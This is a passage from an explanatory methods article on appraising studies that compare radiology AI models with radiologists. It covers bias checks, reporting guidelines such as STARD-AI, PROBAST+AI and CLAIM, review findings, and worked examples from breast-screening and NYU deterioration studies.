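| 6. Rating scale | The paper compares an AUC from yes-or-no answers with one from a continuous score | The model |
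| 7. Number of readers | Two or three readers, or readers from outside the specialty, stand for radiologists in general | Neither, if they are merely few; the model, if they are inexperienced |
| 8. Threshold source | The investigators chose the model's threshold on the study set | The model |
| 9. Weighting | PPV, accuracy, net benefit or calibration comes from raw counts in an enriched set | The more sensitive side, for accuracy and net benefit |
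| 10. Wording of the claim | "AI outperforms radiologists", with no outcome, time window or readers named, or "comparable" with no interval for the difference | Usually the model |

Flaws in a published comparison favour the model more often than the radiologists. One reason is that investigators can adjust the model's threshold after seeing the results, while the radiologists answer only once.

When judging a paper, it is more useful to ask which problems the investigators could still fix than to count the problems. A badly chosen set of exams can reverse the result on its own, while missing sampling fractions don't affect an AUC for the time window used in sampling. If the investigators have the raw ratings and the cohort counts, they can add weights, take the threshold from other data and calculate an interval for the difference. They can't recover a probability from a yes-or-no answer,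 or find out how two radiologists would have read the exams with information they weren't given. In those cases, a reviewer can only ask for a narrower claim.

The NYU study's design supports this claim: "On 200 X-rays from one hospital, half of them from patients who deteriorated within 96 hours, the model's AUC was 0.067 higher than that of two radiologists' averaged ratings." This is clumsier than "AI outperforms radiologists", but it lets another hospital judge how far the result applies to its own patients and staff.

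### What the standards require

Four current standards cover parts of this design. TRIPOD+AI is the reporting guideline for prediction models, and PROBAST+AI is the matching tool for judging their risk of bias. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extends an older guideline for studies of diagnostic tests with 18 new or modified items. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, which now has 44 items.

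None of the four exactly fits a comparison of radiologists with a prognostic model. STARD-AI covers diagnosis. TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI include prognosis but concentrate on the model rather than the people compared with it. The table compares the wording of their items with the ten checks. The STARD-AI entries come from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

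| Check | Closest requirement | What the items leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Source cohort and event rate | STARD-AI: whether the dataset has the distribution of the condition expected in intended use. CLAIM: how well the data match the target population | Little |
| Sampling fractions | STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI: the flow of participants through the study | The number eligible and the number drawn in each outcome group |
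| Choice of exams | STARD-AI and CLAIM: whether the series was consecutive, random or a convenience series | Whether earlier readings influenced the choice |
| Information for each side | STARD-AI: whether readers of the test under study had clinical information or knew the true answers | Whether both sides had the same information |
| What readers heard | None | The event rate that readers knew or assumed |
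| Rating scale | STARD-AI: the result categories of the test under study | The radiologists' scale, if only the AI counts as that test |
| Number of readers | CLAIM: the number and qualifications of the people who set the reference standard | The number and experience of the radiologists compared with the model |
| Threshold source | STARD-AI: the reason for each cut-off, and whether the investigators fixed it in advance | Whether the investigators matched the threshold to the readers in the study |
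| Weighting | PROBAST+AI: whether developers who rebalanced their data evaluated the model on data without that correction | Weights for an enriched reader sample |
| Wording of the claim | STARD-AI, TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM: limitations and implications | Whether the claim covers only the readers and time windows tested |

TRIPOD+AI also has an item on how investigators chose their thresholds, but only for studies that develop a model. A team that tests an existing model on new patients could follow the guideline without explaining why it chose its threshold.

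The STARD-AI item on the distribution of the condition is new, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a copy of the checklist that another research team filled in. It is probably the most useful item for spotting enrichment. But it only requires reporting, so investigators whose study has a 50% event rate can satisfy it by writing that the clinic's rate is 5%, without correcting the PPV.

Users of PROBAST+AI rate a study's risk of bias as low, high or unclear. One of the tool's questions is whether the inclusions and exclusions produced a representative dataset. For a sample with equal numbers of event and non-event patients, the literal answer is no. However, the AUC from that sample may be unbiased, and weights can correct the PPV. Moons and colleagues write that one "no" does not automatically make the whole domain high-risk, so users have to apply their own judgement, and two careful reviewers could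 rate the same reader study differently.

The 2019 version of the tool listed nested case-control data among the appropriate sources. In *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a review of cancer models that used the 2019 version, 30 of 37 validation analyses received "yes" or "probably yes" on the question about data sources. The 2025 version of that question gives no examples. A reviewer who knows only the new wording might think it rules out sampled designs, but I don't read it that way.

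The simplest way to apply PROBAST+AI to a paper like the NYU one is to fill it in twice, once for the full test set and once for the reader sample. Moons and colleagues recommend a separate assessment for each model, and the same reasoning applies when a paper evaluates one model on two sets of patients. The full NYU test set can support claims about calibration and PPV, but the 200 exams in the reader sample can support them only with weights.

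### What reviews of published studies found

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, the Oxford review mentioned earlier for its high share of cancer patients, covers 34 multi-reader studies. All of them compared radiologists with and without AI. The median number of readers was 5.5. (The review gives a range of 2 to 18, although its own table includes a study with 25.)

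By the earlier calculations, five readers and about 160 patients are enough to detect an AUC difference of about 0.10 between radiologists and an algorithm. Comparing the same readers with and without AI requires fewer patients, but the typical study in the review was still too small to detect modest differences reliably.

The Oxford team had concerns about bias in 17 of the 34 studies, including four where the concern was high. Most concerns were about the order of reading, because a radiologist who reads an exam first without AI and later with it may remember it. Four studies had no gap between the two readings, and another four did not report how they dealt with the problem. Remembering exams matters much less when radiologists read each exam once and the investigators compare their readings with a model's.

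The team generally rated patient selection as low-risk, mainly because most studies used the same patients with and without AI. But the choice of patients can still bias such a comparison. One study in the review, by Sui and colleagues, combined 48 normal CT scans with 52 scans showing oesophageal cancers that all the hospital's radiologists had initially missed. In the earlier example, where the radiologists and the model were equally good overall, a sample like this would give the model a 20-point lead in sensitivity.

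The choice of readers can have an effect of similar size. In another study in the review, two general radiologists judged whether tumours of the nose and sinuses had spread towards the eye, a task that specialists in head and neck imaging normally do. Their specificity was 48% without AI and 96% with it. The software might be useful in a hospital without such a specialist, but the result is little evidence of how much it would help one.

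Thresholds were the worst-reported item. Only one of the 23 studies in the Oxford meta-analysis stated its threshold explicitly. Pooled sensitivity was 67% without AI and 79% with it, and pooled specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it. These figures are averages over an unknown mix of thresholds, so a hospital can't use them to predict sensitivity or specificity at any particular threshold.

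Reporting is often incomplete in imaging AI studies. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined earlier reviews and found that the median study reported 68% of the applicable items. At least half of the 421 studies left out the intended sample size, a diagram of patient flow, estimates of accuracy with their precision, or an analysis of the model's errors. A reviewer needs several of these for the checks above. Compliance was higher after CLAIM appeared in 2020 but didn't keep rising in the following years.

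An author's statement that a paper follows CLAIM is weak evidence that it does. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of 118 papers. Only 12 included a completed checklist, and another 70 mentioned following CLAIM without proof. When the reviewers checked the claims against the papers item by item, an average of 81% were valid.

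A study can make a weak comparison despite a good risk-of-bias rating. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten retrospective studies and rated seven as low-risk in every domain of QUADAS-2, a general tool for assessing diagnostic studies. Its four domains are patient selection, the test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. A study could do well on all four and still have compared radiologists' yes-or-no answers with a continuous score.

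Of the other three studies, one presumed that the 46% of its patients without a biopsy had no cancer. This presumption favours radiologists, because their readings often influence who gets a biopsy, whereas flaws in these comparisons usually favour the model. Another study was scored lower for lacking a direct comparison with radiologists, which is odd because the review required one for inclusion.

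Chen and colleagues conclude that AI and radiologists performed comparably. The pooled AUC difference was 0.018 in favour of AI, with a P value of 0.378, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. So AI was probably not much worse than the radiologists on average. But the radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 40% to 99%, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

### How one review handled enriched sets

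The 2026 breast-screening review by Sossavi and colleagues excluded datasets in which more than 10% of exams showed cancer, unless the investigators had reweighted the results to the population rate. This rule makes sense because pooling more studies that share a bias makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. An earlier meta-analysis of more than a million exams had found that AI alone could equal a single radiologist's AUC, but Sossavi and colleagues point out that this conclusion came mainly from enriched reader studies and retrospective cohorts with one reader per exam.

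The 10% limit is still lenient. Sossavi and colleagues give 0.5% as a typical cancer rate in European screening, so a dataset could have 20 times the usual share of cancers and stay within the limit. A reader with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a PPV of 7% at a cancer rate of 0.5% and 61% at a rate of 10%. One included study seems to have been enriched, because its radiologists detected about 29 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 4 to 10 in the others.

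This probably had little effect on the review's main result, which is a ratio of two detection rates. If both sides have the same exams, extra cancers raise both rates by the same factor. The ratio of recall rates is more likely to be distorted, because cancers make up a larger share of the women recalled in an enriched set.

The review also required retrospective studies to have at least 10,000 exams or 100 cancers found at screening. At a 0.5% cancer rate, 10,000 exams include about 50 cancers, and the margin of error on the detection rate is 0.14 percentage points, which is 28% of the rate. A reviewer should therefore look at the number of events before the number of exams.

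The studies here reported their thresholds much better than those in the Oxford review. Most took them from the manufacturer or other data, or set them to meet a target fixed in advance. One study, from Turkey, chose a threshold on its own test set. Its three simulated ways of using AI found 24% to 49% more cancers than standard reading, while the pooled difference across all 13 studies was 1%. Tuning a threshold normally adds only a few percentage points, so it is unlikely to explain most of this gap. But the study is a clear outlier with a known fault, so a reviewer would want to see its result at a threshold chosen on other data.

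### Applying the checks to predictions of future events

The table applies the checks to three comparisons in which at least some of the events happened after the image was taken: Kelly and colleagues' 2026 study of Google's mammography model and the two NYU studies from 2021.

| Study and outcome | Sampling and readers | Scores: model against radiologists | What the design supports |
|---|---|---|---|
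| Kelly and colleagues: breast cancer at screening or within 39 months | 115,973 women at five UK services, with the original first readers' decisions | Sensitivity 54.1% against 43.7%; specificity 94.3% against 95.2% | The model flagged more of the women who had or developed cancer than first readers did at work, with slightly more false alarms |
| Shamout and colleagues: deterioration within 96 hours | 100 of 156 event exams and 100 of 614 others, with two readers | AUC 0.808 against 0.741 for the averaged ratings | On this sample, the model ranked patients about as well as these two radiologists, and possibly better |
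| Sriram and colleagues: death within 96 hours | 200 sequences of X-rays, with two readers | AUC 0.814 against 0.643 and 0.631 | The model ranked patients by risk of death better than these two radiologists |

Kelly and colleagues have the best sampling of the three studies, with no enrichment to correct for and no artificial event rate to influence the radiologists. The weakness is in the question each side answered. The first readers decided whether a woman needed more tests now and were not asked how likely she was to develop cancer over the next three years.

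The radiologists could hardly have scored well on cancers found at the next screening, because if they recalled a woman and tests found her cancer, it counted as detected at the first screening. A first reader could get credit for a later cancer only by flagging a woman whom colleagues or further tests then cleared. The model's flags did not affect what happened next, so it could get credit for any later cancer it flagged. For cancers found at the first screening, verification bias favours the radiologists instead. The overall sensitivity combines the two groups, so it does not isolate either detection or prediction.

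The model had some ability to predict future cancers. It flagged 25% of the women whose cancer was found at the next screening, compared with 5.7% of women without cancer, but it correctly located only about 13% of these later cancers. Its other correct flags could be due to chance or to general signs of risk, such as dense breast tissue.

The same problem arises in any study of scans that radiologists originally read as normal, such as CT scans of people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. The original radiologists did not report any of the cancers in such a study, so the radiologists' low score would not be their sensitivity for pancreatic cancer in general. New readers who know why the scans were chosen may also search them far more carefully than they would at work. The study can still show whether a model would be useful as a second check on scans read as normal.

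The first NYU study does well on the first four checks, which cover the sampling and the information available to each side. It does worse on the later ones, mainly because it used only two readers, reported unweighted results for the three shorter time windows and gave no interval for the difference between the model and the radiologists.

The result for deaths in the second NYU study is the table's strongest evidence of a difference, even though it has the same small number of radiologists. The model's AUC was 0.171 higher than the better radiologist's, about three times the standard error of the difference if the errors in the two AUCs are unrelated, which gives a P value of about 0.003. The team scored four outcomes over at least two time windows, so the largest gap may be partly luck. Multiplying the P value by eight, a strict correction for eight comparisons, still gives about 0.02.

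This applies only to the two radiologists tested. A reviewer should also ask how the team sampled the 200 sequences. If it enriched the set with patients who had any adverse event, the AUCs for death need weights too, and weighting could shrink or widen the lead.
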